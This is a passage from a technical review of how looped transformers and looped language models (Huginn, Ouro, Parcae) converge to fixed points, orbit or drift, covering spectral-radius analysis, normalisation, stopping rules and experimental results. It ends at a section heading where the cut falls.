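To compare the shapes of these regions, Labovich drew random pairs of slopes and moved each pair to the nearest stable one. The smaller slope in the stable pair was typically less than 1% of the larger with internal recall, and between 17% and 41% with external recall, where the figure depended on how widely the random slopes were spread. The easiest way to stabilise internal recall is therefore to make one slope almost zero, but the loop's slope is then close to 1 and convergence is slow.

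The trained Sudoku networks showed a similar difference. Without normalisation after each update, those with internal recall converged in none of 20 runs (five puzzles on each of four networks), while those with external recall converged in 16. However, no unnormalised network with external recall solved any hard problems when the spectral radius of the matrix A exceeded 1.1, and higher learning rates tended to raise this radius.

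These results go against the common rule that a transformer should have an unbroken residual path, which helps ordinary deep networks because gradients can travel along it to the early layers. Labovich argues that looped networks with recall need it less, since every loop has its own connection to the problem, and that the path makes it harder for the state to settle.

### Normalising after each update

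A normaliser rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Many transformers normalise only the input to each sublayer (pre-norm), so the state on the residual path can keep growing. Outer normalisation instead rescales the sum of the old state and the update. This multiplies the loop's Jacobian by the normaliser's Jacobian, which can shrink the spectral radius.

*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) explains when this factor, the normaliser's slope, is small. A normaliser gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), so a disturbance of a given size changes the output a tenth as much for the second vector. The slope is inversely proportional to the size of the input or, for normalisers that subtract the mean, to its spread. If the sum entering the normaliser is five times the standard size, normalising shrinks most disturbances fivefold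 and removes changes in length altogether. If the sum is smaller than the standard size, normalising amplifies disturbances.

In one of Labovich's Sudoku networks with external recall and outer normalisation, A had a spectral radius of 1.61, but the full loop had a spectral radius of 0.96. When Labovich left the normalisers' factors out of the calculation at the same states, the figure rose to 5.59, and in other networks it rose as high as 2,130. The factors therefore matter, but these figures are a poor guide to how unstable a network trained without normalisation would be, because inserting a factor of ten just before a normaliser would make such a figure ten times larger without changing the network's behaviour. The networks trained without outer normalisation had spectral radii between 0.93 and 0.97 when they had external recall and converged.

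Labovich found that the similarity between tokens in the single-layer networks fell by more than half between the start and the fixed point. This suggests that normalisation did not stabilise the loop by making all the tokens alike, which would have destroyed information.

### Where the gains come from

The table gives the percentage of hard problems solved, averaged over ten training runs at the best learning rate tested. Peri-norm normalises each sublayer's input and output but not the sum of the old state and the update. The GRU gate replaces that sum with a learned blend of the two. Labovich counts the GRU gate as a form of outer normalisation, along with post-norm, which is the plain version.

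| Design | Sudoku | Chess | 512-bit prefix sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall, best of four designs | 8.5 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| External recall, pre-norm | 21.3 | 34.7 | 95.6 |
| External recall, peri-norm | 20.3 | 36.8 | 90.0 |
| External recall, post-norm | 16.8 | 37.0 | 99.5 |
| External recall, GRU gate | 8.5 | 41.3 | 99.9 |
| Internal recall, pre-norm | 2.1 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Internal recall, peri-norm | 14.4 | 25.6 | 0.1 |
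| Internal recall, post-norm | 34.7 | 35.5 | 98.8 |
| Internal recall, GRU gate | 6.3 | 36.2 | 92.9 |

The best network with outer normalisation beat the best one without it by 13 percentage points on Sudoku and 4.5 on chess, but neither gain comes from outer normalisation alone. On Sudoku, the best normalised network also used internal recall, while the best unnormalised one used external recall. Among networks with external recall, post-norm lowered the Sudoku score from 21.3% to 16.8%. On chess, the best normalised network used the GRU gate, which adds about 40% more weights, while post-norm reached 37.0%. A 15-layer transformer without loops reached 40.5% on chess, so that task may not need much iteration.

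The clearest support for the theory comes from internal recall, the design whose unnormalised version had the narrowest stable region. Switching this design from pre-norm to post-norm greatly raised its score on all three tasks.

Results varied widely between training runs. At the middle learning rate, external recall with pre-norm averaged 69.7% on prefix sums with a standard deviation of 46.6 points, so some runs solved nearly everything and others almost nothing. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* attributes such spreads to increasing the number of loops with sequence length during training, and finds that random loop counts reduce them. Labovich's training already varied the number of loops, so that cannot fully explain the spread here.

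Convergence was a poor guide to accuracy across designs. The most accurate Sudoku network tested for convergence solved 37.1% of the hard puzzles but converged on only two of five inputs. Another converged on four of five but solved no hard puzzles. The convergence tests used only five easy validation puzzles per network. Labovich also does not compare convergence with correctness on individual puzzles, so the two could still be linked within a single network.

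### Attraction without a useful answer, and answers without a fixed point

Labovich describes the three properties as necessary but not sufficient. They are also local, and as in the earlier sinh example, the spectral radius doesn't show how large the basin of attraction is. A hard puzzle may have a suitable fixed point that the network never reaches from its usual starting state.

A network can also converge to an attracting fixed point where its readout no longer gives the right answer. Buehlmaier trained a small looped transformer to carry a symbol along a sequence, one position per loop, always using eight loops and injecting the input at each one. Accuracy was 100% after eight loops, 42% after ten and at chance from twelve onwards. Training made the fixed point more stable, lowering the spectral radius there from 0.84 to about 0.72, but the readout could extract the answer only from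 a state the network passed through before settling. When training varied the number of loops between 7 and 16, accuracy stayed high within that range but dropped outside it.

The claim that the properties are necessary assumes that a network can run indefinitely only if it reaches a fixed point. DT-Net is a counterexample, because Knutson and colleagues found that its answers stay correct while its state cycles.

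Much of the framework extends to such cases. Each point of a two-point cycle is a fixed point of the doubled step, meaning the step applied twice. If the doubled step has a spectral radius below 1 there, the cycle attracts nearby states, and Labovich's result about smooth dependence applies to each of its points. In the earlier example x → −a·tanh(x), with a = 1.5, the doubled step has a slope of about 0.16 on the cycle. Raising a to 1.51 moves the two points smoothly from ±1.288 to about ±1.302. Unlike a fixed point, which gives a constant answer under any readout, a cycle gives one only if the readout returns the same answer at every point.

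Labovich also considers states that move while the readout stays the same, calls them "joint fixed points", and argues that they too are isolated in networks without recall. The argument assumes that moving the state in any direction changes the readout. But one of Labovich's examples, a readout that normalises the state, is unaffected by changes in the state's length. If the state consists of two numbers, requiring T(u) to point in the same direction as u gives one equation in two unknowns, whose solutions typically form a curve. The number of fixed points is therefore a poor guide to how many states can share an answer.

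### Bounding the whole step

An earlier design makes convergence a property of the whole step rather than of one fixed point. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, started from DT-Net and found that its trained convolutions often had spectral norms above 1, meaning that they could enlarge the state at each repetition. In long runs the numbers sometimes overflowed. Their version, DT-L, aims to make the step a contraction, with these changes:

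- Training divides each convolution acting on the state by its spectral norm plus a small constant, so that it should not enlarge differences between states.
- The residual sum x + B(x), where B is the block of layers, could nearly double a difference even if B contracts. DT-L uses the weighted average (1 − γ)x + γB(x) instead, with a learned γ between 0 and 1 for each channel.
- The problem enters through a separate convolution with no limit on its size. It adds the same amount to any two states, so it cannot push them apart.

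Bear and colleagues chose a contraction factor close to 1 so that distant parts of the problem could still interact before the state settled.

They trained 30 copies each of DT-L and DT-Net on 32-bit prefix sums and tested them on 512 bits. DT-L exceeded 90% accuracy in 28 runs and DT-Net in two. Both had 32 channels, whereas Bansal and colleagues had given DT-Net 400 for this task, so the comparison mainly shows that the constraint makes small networks reliable. Part of the gain may also come from DT-L's different activation function, which improved extrapolation when they used it in DT-Net.

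On other tasks the benefits varied. DT-L extrapolated from 17×17 to 33×33 mazes, but when trained on 9×9 mazes it often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger ones. On chess it did about as well as DT-Net. On the travelling salesperson problem (finding a short tour of a set of cities), DT-L trained on 15 cities and produced 30-city tours with an average length of 6.02, compared with 15.0 for random tours and 3.50 for going to the nearest unvisited city each time.

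The guarantee may also be weaker than it sounds. Bear and colleagues describe the contraction factor as approximate. They measured DT-Net's spectral norms by flattening each convolution's weights into a matrix, which can understate how much the convolution stretches its input. For example, a kernel with three weights of 0.577 has a flattened norm of 1 but multiplies a long constant signal by 1.73. If DT-L's normalisation also flattens the weights, as the standard method does, the step is not guaranteed to be a strict contraction.

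This approach is hard to apply to transformers because standard attention has no global bound on how much it can enlarge a difference between states. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), a study of ordinary transformers, replaces or modifies several components to obtain a bound, but reports that high performance still required allowing a bound above 1.

A bound on the whole step also excludes many networks that would settle anyway. Buehlmaier examined nine looped transformers with random weights that had settled at fixed points. Their spectral radii averaged 0.84, but a single loop could temporarily enlarge a disturbance by an average factor of 1.88, which a contraction would not allow.

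Later designs use looser constraints. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) scales the residual updates and derives a bound on the size of the state, but this bound alone does not force the state to settle. Yang and colleagues penalise an estimate of the spectral radius during training. Finding the fixed point for every training example would take too much computation, so they apply the penalty at states along the run. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Jacobian to find the Jacobian's dominant direction, but their estimate uses only one step, so it can still include temporary growth. The penalty may therefore also discourage some harmless disturbances of the kind Buehlmaier measured.

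## Huginn: a language model that settles on almost every token

The looped transformers in the previous section were small, and most solved puzzles. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn-0125, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its training doesn't directly reward a state that stops changing. Later researchers nevertheless found that the state settles on all but about two in every 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems.

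Language has no equivalent of maze size, so the experiments on Huginn mostly run the model for longer instead of making the problem harder. They use up to 128 loops, compared with an average of 32 in training.

### Design and training

Huginn has eight transformer layers. An opening block of two layers converts the text into vectors, a middle block of four layers repeats, and a closing block of two layers turns the final state into probabilities for the next token. Each token has its own latent state of 5,280 numbers. With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

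The state starts as random noise, and at every loop a trained matrix combines it with the output of the opening block. Training draws a random number of loops for each small batch of text, usually a little below 32 and occasionally far above it. Gradients pass through only the last eight loops, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts the next token.

Two training runs failed before Huginn's succeeded. In the first, all tokens ended up with the same state. In the second, the repeated block's output came not to depend on the incoming state, so predictions were as good after one loop as after 32. Such a block reaches a fixed point in one loop from any starting state, so it is perfectly stable and path independent, but repeating it is useless. Geiping and colleagues fixed this by changing the normalisation and lowering the learning rate.

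The successful model improves with more loops. With worked examples in the prompt, it solved no GSM8K problems after one loop and 42% after 32. The number of useful loops depends on the prompt. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no examples, and after about 32 when it contained 25 to 50.

### Orbits and sliders

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 loops and measured how far the state after each loop was from the final state. Tokens converged at different speeds. Convergence was slow on the key words of a question and at the start of the model's reply, and three identical dots in the same text behaved differently.

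They also plotted the states of selected tokens along the first six principal components. For many tokens, the state settled. For others it circled, which they call an orbit, as on the "3" in a maths question that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette". On the word "wrong" in another prompt, the state moved steadily in one direction, which they call a slider. In this report's terms, an orbit is a cycle or closed loop and a slider is drift.

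Geiping and colleagues suggest that both patterns help the model compute. Orbits could play the same role as the periodic patterns that other researchers found in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic, and a slider could count how many loops have passed. The team did not test these conjectures by removing an orbit or a slider and checking whether the answer changed.

There is some evidence against the idea that sliders count loops. When Geiping and colleagues gave the repeated block the loop number as an extra input, the resulting models could not extrapolate to more loops. A slider that counted loops would supply the same information, so it would probably cause the same problem.

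The plots also cannot show whether an orbit lasts. A disturbance that rotates while shrinking by 1% per loop still has 28% of its original size after 128 loops. It would look much like a permanent orbit, even though the state is converging to a fixed point.

### The same behaviour from different starts

Geiping and colleagues also restarted Huginn from several random states. Each token showed the same fixed point, orbit or drift every time, so they conclude that the model is path independent. They based this on plots of trajectories and did not report a score like the one Anil and colleagues devised.

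Huginn's answers can still depend on its random start. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, ran it from 100 random starts on each of a set of maths and programming problems, and on some problems it gave both right and wrong answers. This could happen even if each token had only one attractor. Huginn writes its answer one token at a time, so a tiny difference remaining between two runs after 32 loops can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks. From then on, the runs are processing different text.

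### Counting the tokens that do not settle

Plots of selected tokens do not show how common orbits are. Blayney and colleagues counted them in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, using every token in the GSM8K test set. For each token, their classifier works as follows:

1. Run 128 loops and compute the cosine similarity between the state after each earlier loop and the state after the last one. This gives a series of 127 numbers.
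2. Fit a straight line to the series and subtract it, so that a steady trend does not hide an oscillation.
3. Compute the frequency spectrum of what remains, and find the strongest frequency and its amplitude.
4. Label the token a fixed point if at least 90% of the original similarities are 0.95 or higher.
5. Otherwise, label it an orbit if the oscillation spans at least 0.05 from peak to trough and completes at least two cycles.
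6. Otherwise, label it a slider if the fitted line rises by more than 0.05 over the whole run. Anything left over is "unknown".

The table shows the results for Huginn with different system prompts, the instructions placed before the question.

| System prompt | Tokens that do not settle | Questions with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short instruction about maths | 0.01% | 0.45% |
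| Long persona | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding as long as the persona | 0.05% | 0.83% |

The test set has 1,319 questions, so 0.76% is 10 questions and 2.81% is 37. The persona prompt, which Geiping and colleagues used for their plots of orbits, describes a thoughtful assistant named Huginn. This prompt produced about seven times as many unsettled tokens as using no prompt, and nearly all of them were orbits. Padding of the same length had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase. A Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one settled almost everywhere. Without a system prompt, one question contained an orbit.

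Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact percentages depend heavily on the thresholds, which they chose by looking at trajectories. Under all the settings they tried, unsettled tokens were rare but more common with the persona prompt.

The classifier also counts small orbits as settled, because it checks for a fixed point first and its similarity threshold is 0.95. Huginn normalises its state after every loop, so successive states have similar lengths, and a similarity of 0.95 between two states of equal length corresponds to a distance of about 32% of that length. The cycles that Anil and colleagues found in maze solvers had residuals of at most 1.5% of the state's length, so the classifier would have counted them as fixed points. The table therefore shows only that large orbits are rare in Huginn.

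The classifier can also reject a token that settles. A token passes the fixed-point test only if at most 12 of its 127 similarities fall below 0.95, so one that takes 20 loops to get close to its final state fails even if it then stays there. Since so few tokens fail, nearly all of them must reach a similarity of 0.95 to their final state early in the run.

Measurements of the change from one loop to the next also suggest that Huginn settles. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) tracks Huginn's attention keys, the vectors the model uses to select which earlier tokens to read. Their relative change per loop falls steadily from 0.54 to 0.014.

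### A settled loop still changes from layer to layer

Huginn shows the cyclic fixed points described earlier, in which the state changes from layer to layer but not from one loop to the next. Suppose a loop has two layers, where the first halves a number and the second adds 1. The loop then maps x to x/2 + 1, which has a fixed point at 2. At that fixed point, each loop takes the number from 2 to 1 and back to 2, so it alternates if recorded after every layer but stays at 2 if recorded once per loop.

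Blayney and colleagues have a short proof for any number of layers. If the layers B₁ to B₄ together return the state u to itself, then

B₄(B₃(B₂(B₁(u)))) = u.

Applying B₁ to both sides shows that the state B₁(u) also returns to itself after passing through B₂, B₃, B₄ and B₁. The same step works for the remaining layers, so each layer has its own fixed point.

They checked this on 256 GSM8K problems by measuring how far the state after each layer was from its value in loop 128. Each layer's state quickly approached a separate fixed point. The attention patterns necessarily settled too, because each changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in its layer's input. Each layer therefore ends up attending to the same tokens with the same weights in every loop.

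A token can also orbit across loops while its state changes from layer to layer. In the example that Blayney and colleagues plotted, the orbit appeared after every layer. But across the test set, the classifier often labelled a token as orbiting after one layer and settled after another. If the whole sequence had settled after one layer, it would have settled after all of them. The mixed labels therefore probably reflect the classifier's thresholds, since the same orbit can be wide after one layer and narrow after the next.

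### Tokens settle after different numbers of loops

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, measured how many loops each token takes to converge. They used their own models, which follow Huginn's design but are smaller (100 million parameters in this experiment). For each token, they divided the change in the state at each loop by the length of the previous state. They counted a token as converged from the first loop after which this relative change stayed below 2%.

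One model was trained with an average of five loops. When it was run for 32 loops, 13,707 of the 13,709 tokens examined converged. Later tokens often converged before earlier ones, and a token's position in the text was only weakly correlated with the number of loops it needed (0.14). Each token's state depends on earlier tokens through attention, but a token can settle before them if it gives little attention weight to those that are still changing.

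In longer runs of 64 loops, the median token in this model converged at loop 7. In a second model, trained with an average of 25 loops, the median was loop 11. The models also differed in other ways, so training with more loops may not be the cause of the later convergence.

A limit of 2% per loop is fairly loose, because thirty changes of that size in the same direction could move a state by more than half its length. Huang and colleagues also measured the attention keys and values in the second model. Over five loops, these changed by 1.23% around loop 25 and still by 0.59% around loop 160. Their "fixed points" include states that are only approximately stationary, and they caution that their measurements do not establish how well a stopping rule based on the residual would work.

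### Why models of this kind settle

Huginn's training combines input injection, a random number of loops, and gradients through only the last few loops. Huang and colleagues varied these separately in their 100-million-parameter models. The table shows perplexity on a text benchmark (lower is better), and every model in it had input injection. A model that has settled should do about as well after 64 loops as after five.

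| Loops in training | Gradient passes through | Perplexity after 5 loops | Perplexity after 64 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | All loops | 20.6 | 26.1 |
| Always 5 | Last 2 loops | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| Random, averaging 5 | All loops | 21.2 | 20.9 |
| Random, averaging 5 | Last 5 loops | 21.3 | 21.1 |

Either random loop counts or shortened gradients were enough to keep long runs usable. Huang and colleagues compare shortened gradients to the progressive loss used for DT-Net, and explain that shortening the gradients favours states that further loops do not change. It reduced accuracy somewhat at the training length when every run had five loops. It failed without input injection, because training then erased the text from the state.

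Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model needs each token's earlier states. Normally, when a token is in its third loop, its attention reads what earlier tokens stored in their third loop. They kept only what each earlier token had stored in its last loop, which should make little difference if those tokens have settled. In models with 1.6 billion parameters, this change lowered GSM8K accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2% for the model trained with exactly five loops, but raised it from 44.4% to 47.6% for the one trained with random loop counts. Settling therefore lets the model store much less.

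### When to stop

If tokens need different numbers of loops, stopping each one at the right time would save computation. Geiping and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities after successive loops using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. When the divergence fell below 0.0005, the model stopped looping and chose the token, without any special training for this. It scored 5.56 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 5.63 without early stopping. Moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school maths questions. Starting each token from the previous token's final state, instead of from noise, saved another one or two loops.

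This rule looks at the output, so it can stop a model whose state is still orbiting, provided that the readout hides the movement. But it has to compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary after every loop. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, propose a cheaper rule based on how much the movement itself changes. If Δ(t) is the change in the state at loop t, their rule computes

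a(t) = ‖Δ(t) − Δ(t−1)‖,

which they call the acceleration, and stops when it is below a threshold twice in a row.

Pappone and colleagues tested it on a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2, with three groups of layers that each loop separately. Within each group, the steps shrank quickly over 5 to 10 loops but kept changing direction, so the state followed a spiral. They argue that a rule based on step size can stop the loop too early, because the steps can be small while their direction is still changing.

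Raising the threshold of the acceleration rule from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, with almost no loss of quality. The output rule also preserved quality but was slower. The step-size rule lost quality once its threshold exceeded 0.001.

Much of this difference in quality may come from a delay rather than from the use of acceleration, because the acceleration rule requires two low values in a row and the step-size rule does not. The two rules measure nearly the same quantity. The cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, and for two steps of equal length at such angles, the acceleration is 84% to 100% of the step length.

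The three rules differ more clearly on the simple behaviours from the start of this report. The table assumes that the state moves by more than the threshold unless it settles.

| Behaviour | Step size | Acceleration | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Steady drift, x → x + 1 | Never stops | Stops almost at once | Stops if the readout ignores the drift |
| Two-point cycle | Never stops | Never stops | Stops if both points give the same output |
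| Steady rotation | Never stops | Never stops | Stops if the readout ignores the rotation |

The acceleration rule would stop on a perfect slider, because each step is the same as the last. This is harmless if the drift does not affect the answer, but the rule provides no way to check that.

Even the output can change a lot without changing the answer. Luo and Yu (2026) studied this on multiple-choice questions in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*. Suppose the leading answer is 2 points ahead of the second and 5 ahead of the third. If the third then gains 3 points, the leader is still 2 points ahead of both. But the change is larger than the leader's margin over the second, so a stopping rule based only on the size of the change would keep the model running.

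One analysis compared Huginn's scores at loops 8, 16 and 24 with its final scores at loop 32. A test that accounted for which answers gained and how far behind they were could confirm the final choice earlier than a test based on the size of the change in relative scores, by about 7 loops on one set of questions and 10 on another. The analysis used only 32 questions from each set. It also needs the final scores, so it measures the possible savings but is not a working stopping rule.

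The answer can also be present in the latent state long before the run ends. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a method for reading words from that state. On a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable by the second or third loop and stayed readable through all 16. The answer to a difficult riddle became readable later and was less clear. These are single examples, but they fit the finding that harder text takes longer.

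### Do orbits lead to wrong answers?

None of these studies tested whether Huginn is more likely to be wrong when a token orbits. Blayney and colleagues found that the model's attention stayed broadly consistent from loop to loop on the question with the widest orbit.

Du and colleagues ran the closest experiment. On problems where different starting points gave both right and wrong answers, the states that led to right answers lay closer together than those that led to wrong ones. They also report that the states almost converge in the last few loops. The spread is a difference between runs, so it does not show that the state within a wrong run keeps moving.

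They also trained a small classifier to predict from the sequence of latent states whether the answer would be right. It scored close to 1 on simple maths problems and about 0.8 on programming, where 1 means it always rates right answers above wrong ones and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The latent states therefore contain information about correctness that a residual would not capture. Some of that information may be how hard the problem is, because the classifier compared runs on different problems as well as different runs on the same problem.

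Orbits in the question can explain few of Huginn's mistakes. Without a system prompt, it solved about 28% of GSM8K problems after 32 loops and failed on about 72%. Only 0.76% of the questions contained an unsettled token, so even if Huginn got all of those wrong, they would make up about 1% of its errors. This leaves out tokens that the model writes in its answer and orbits too small for the classifier to detect. Huginn evidently settles on most of the questions it gets wrong, so settling does not indicate that its answer is right.

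A direct test would compare accuracy on questions with and without orbits, but GSM8K is too small for a precise comparison. Even with the persona prompt, which makes orbits more common, only 37 questions contain an unsettled token, and accuracy measured on 37 questions has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. A larger set of problems, run with the same prompt, could allow a precise comparison.

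## Ouro and Parcae: what happens when the state keeps drifting

Huginn's state settles on almost every token. In Ouro, another family of looped language models, the smaller model's state is still changing after 128 loops, and its accuracy falls once it runs past the four loops used in training. A third family, Parcae, limits how much of the old state each loop carries forward. Small variants of Parcae provide the most direct test so far of whether drift causes the loss of accuracy.

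### Ouro beyond four loops

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro in two sizes, 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Each loop runs the whole stack of layers, 24 in the smaller model and 48 in the larger. Ouro has no input injection, so the text enters only as the starting state. The researchers began training with eight loops but cut the number to four after the loss spiked.

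The readout makes a prediction after every loop, and the training loss is a weighted average over these predictions. A small trained component, the exit gate, sets the weights and can later determine when to stop looping. Training therefore optimizes predictions after one to four loops but does not constrain what a fifth loop does.

With four loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model solves 78.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with nearly three times as many parameters. The table gives scores (in per cent) for other numbers of loops. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while OlympiadBench and AIME contain competition problems. The "Thinking" versions were also trained to write out long solutions.

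| Model and benchmark | 1 loop | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 2.6B, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| 1.4B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| 2.6B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 24.3 |

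By eight loops, the base models have lost two or three points on MMLU, while the larger Thinking model has lost about half its score on both competitions. Part of the difference may come from the length of the answers, since a written solution can fail at any of thousands of tokens, while a multiple-choice question tests a single prediction. But length doesn't explain why the smaller Thinking model loses only five points on the same problems.

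Some behaviour improves with extra loops. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's responses to harmful requests keep getting safer beyond four loops.

### How far the state moves

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney and colleagues tested four models with the measurement from the previous section, the distance from each state to the state at loop 128. This distance is zero at loop 128 by definition, so only how early it falls is informative. It fell quickly for Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted into a looped one, but the state of Ouro 1.4B kept moving throughout. Ouro's attention patterns were similar from loop to loop over the first eight loops but changed in later ones.

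Ouro normalises its state after every loop, so the state cannot grow without limit. This movement could be slow drift, a very long cycle or irregular wandering, and the distance to the final state does not show which.

Ouro's design probably contributes to the drift. Blayney and colleagues also tested 12-layer models with random weights. Without input injection, the state did not settle under any arrangement of normalisation they tried. With injection, it settled under most of them, but not under Ouro's.

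The larger Ouro model complicates this account. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues compared eight looped models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), running the Ouro models for six loops. They counted a token as settled if the last steps of its state were less than a quarter the size of the first ones. By this test, Ouro-1.4B settled on only 10–19% of tokens, but Ouro-2.6B settled on 93–96% and the three models with input injection on 98–100%. The test is lenient, because a state would pass if its steps shrank to a fifth of their first size and stayed there, even though it would never come to rest.

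By this measure, settling does not reliably predict which Ouro models keep their accuracy. Extra training in reasoning made the 1.4B model settle more often, on 40–62% of tokens, but its accuracy still falls after five loops. The 2.6B base model settles on most tokens, yet the Thinking model built from it has the steepest accuracy losses in the table.

Olszowiec and colleagues also compared maths problems at five levels of difficulty. In every model, the share of tokens that settled differed by less than 3 percentage points between the easiest and hardest levels. These language models therefore do not take visibly longer to settle on harder maths problems, unlike the maze solvers and prefix-sum networks, which need more repetitions as the problem grows.

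Without injection, Ouro also cannot recover the prompt once noise has corrupted it. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise four times as large as the starting state, Ouro produced broken or unrelated text. Noise fifty times as large left the models with injection largely unaffected. The comparison is unfair to Ouro, because those models start from random noise anyway, whereas the noise added to Ouro corrupts its only copy of the prompt.

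Researchers disagree about whether Ouro, like models that settle, can work with only what each token stored in its last loop. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, cite a test in which keeping only the last loop's storage made Ouro's GSM8K accuracy collapse, and they attribute this to its failure to settle. But Zhu and colleagues found that keeping only the last loop's storage while the model writes its answer lowered accuracy only from 78.92% to 78.85%. Sharing storage across loops while the model read the question lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, so the two results may differ because the tests shared storage for different tokens.

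### The part of the step that carries the old state

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, separate the step of a looped model into three parts:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + R(x(t), e).

Here e is the encoded text, the matrix A carries the old state forward, the matrix B injects the text, and R covers everything else, including attention. Leaving out R gives the linearised update

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e.

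From a start at zero, the state after t loops is

x(t) = (I + A + A² + … + Aᵗ⁻¹)·B·e.

If the spectral radius of A is below 1, the later terms shrink and the sum converges to (I − A)⁻¹·B·e. If A is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is 1, each loop adds another copy of B·e, so the state grows in proportion to the number of loops. The table shows this for a state that is a single number, with B·e = 1.

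| Loops | State with A = 0.25 | State with A = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.328 | 4 |
| 16 | 1.333 | 16 |
| 128 | 1.333 | 128 |

With A = 1, this is the earlier counting step x → x + 1, which carries any error forward unchanged. If A is greater than 1, the state grows exponentially, reaching about 2 million after 128 loops when A = 1.1.

Some earlier models add the encoded text to the state, which makes A the identity. Others, like Huginn, join the two and multiply by a trained matrix, so the spectral radius of A can take any value. Prairie and colleagues trained models of this second kind without normalising the state and found that the learned spectral radius was 1 or more in the runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in the successful runs.

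Parcae rules out such values. Its A is diagonal with entries exp(−Δ·exp(a)), where Δ is positive, so every entry stays between 0 and 1 whatever value a takes during training. In tests at five learning rates, Parcae trained successfully at all five, a version with a normalised state at the lowest two, and the unconstrained design only at the lowest. Parcae also reduced perplexity by up to 6.3% compared with earlier looped models.

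The constraint does not guarantee that the state settles under the full step, because R also depends on the state. If A = 0.25 and R(x) = x, the total slope is 1.25 and the state diverges. If A = 1 and R(x) = −0.5x, the total slope is 0.5 and the state settles. The linear analysis also doesn't apply directly to Ouro or Huginn, since both normalise their state. Finding out whether limiting A changes how a trained model behaves therefore requires experiments.

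### Five models that differ in how they carry the state

Blayney and colleagues ran that experiment with the 140-million-parameter version of Parcae. They replaced A with a single number ρ, which multiplies the whole state at each loop, and trained four models, with ρ fixed at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. A fifth model kept Parcae's usual learned values for A. Training used a random number of loops for each run, with a mean of 8 and a maximum of 16. They then ran the models for up to 128 loops.

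With ρ = 1.0, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose once the model ran for more loops than in training. In the stable models, the size of the state levelled off and perplexity stayed steady up to 128 loops.

Blayney and colleagues tracked the attention patterns with a mixing score, which measures how widely each token spreads its attention over the tokens available to it. The score is 0 if all the attention goes to one token, 0.5 if it is split equally between two of four available tokens, and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them. Each layer has its own typical score, so the scores across a loop form a profile of what the layers do. At ρ = 0.25, the profiles from loops 17 to 128 stayed close to the profile at loop 16, but at ρ = 1.0 they moved far away from it, so the layers no longer performed the functions they had learned.

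This is much better evidence than a comparison between Ouro and Huginn, which differ in size, data and design. The four models with a fixed ρ deliberately differed only in the value of ρ, and only the model whose state kept growing got worse. The experiment supports a causal link between unstable carry-over and failure in long runs, at least in small models.

It is less clear whether accuracy falls because the state keeps moving or because it grows. At ρ = 1.0 the state does both, and either could put it outside the range that the layers saw in training. Ouro's state moves without growing indefinitely, and Ouro also loses accuracy, so growth cannot be the only cause. The result also depends on one model with ρ = 1.0, and training runs can differ greatly in how well they extrapolate. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* reports that accuracy on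 longer additions had a standard deviation of up to 0.122 between runs of a looped transformer, compared with 0.009 for an ordinary three-layer one. Repeating the experiment with several models at ρ = 1.0, and some just below it, would make the conclusion firmer.

A growing state can also look settled if convergence is measured by cosine similarity. When a state of length 100 receives an update of length 1 at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the old and new states is 0.99995, even though the same update would move a shorter state no farther. Blayney and colleagues saw this in random models without injection, where the state appeared to converge by cosine similarity but grew without limit.

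### Training Ouro to settle

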